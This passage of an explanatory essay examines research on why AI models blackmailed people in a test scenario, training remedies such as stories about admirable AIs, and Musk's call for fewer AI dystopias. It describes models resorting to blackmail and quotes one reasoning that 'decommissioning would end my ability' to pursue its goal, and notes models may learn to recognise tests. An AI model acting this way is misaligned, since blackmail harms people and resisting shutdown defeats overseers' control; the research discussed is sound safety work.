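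In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning behind this. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it gave Claude little guidance for acting alone with access to email. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

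They then trained models on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In the best case this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described an AI handling an awkward conversation calmly. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

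These results show that good stories help, but they don't show that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. Silicon Canals had reported that science fiction was the proven cause, and published a correction in October 2026. The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is almost exactly the argument in Russell's coffee robot example, and a model could work it out from its goal without having read any stories about evil computers. It could also have learned the argument from Russell's or Bostrom's warnings, which are on the internet too.

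The most efficient remedy was to train the model on conversations in which it advised *people* about ethical dilemmas, rather than on stories. This reduced misbehaviour in these tests from 22 percent to almost zero.

### Musk's call for fewer dystopias

In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people should be careful about putting too many AI dystopias online, because AIs learn from everything there. Semana reports that he gave *The Terminator* as an example and asked for more utopian stories, perhaps with the AI as a friendly assistant or a gardener. He preferred the word "protopia", meaning a future better than the present but not perfect.

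He has a reasonable point, since removing discussion of AI did improve the small models in the pretraining experiment. But adding good examples improved them much more, and doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that removal might also do indirect harm. Many of the useful documents described an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it, so a writer who avoids the danger might also leave out the AI's decision to reject it.

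None of this requires novelists to change what they write. In that experiment, most of the benefit came from half a billion tokens of good examples added at the very end of the first stage. AI models wrote this text, which is as long as roughly 4,000 novels. A company worried about the effect of *The Terminator*, such as Musk's, can also filter its own training data.

Without warnings about AI going wrong, voters and politicians would have less reason to demand that anyone fix the problem. Wiener's bottle factory and Good's doubts about survival are warnings of this kind, and the blackmail test was partly meant as one. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Later models may have been trained on reports of the test, which could make them better at recognising it or more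 likely to imitate the blackmail. But further training can change a model so much that publishing the warning and training the model well makes more sense than suppressing the warning for the model's sake.

What the utopias would teach AI models also matters. The good AI in the pretraining experiment builds a successor that follows its developers' specification, even when its own preferences differ. Musk, by contrast, repeated to Isaacson his doubt that people could control far more intelligent machines, and added, "So I hope the AI is nice to us." An AI could be nice to people and still make their decisions for them. A model that learned from thousands of stories about such an AI might become kind, and also learn that a kind machine is supposed to be in charge.
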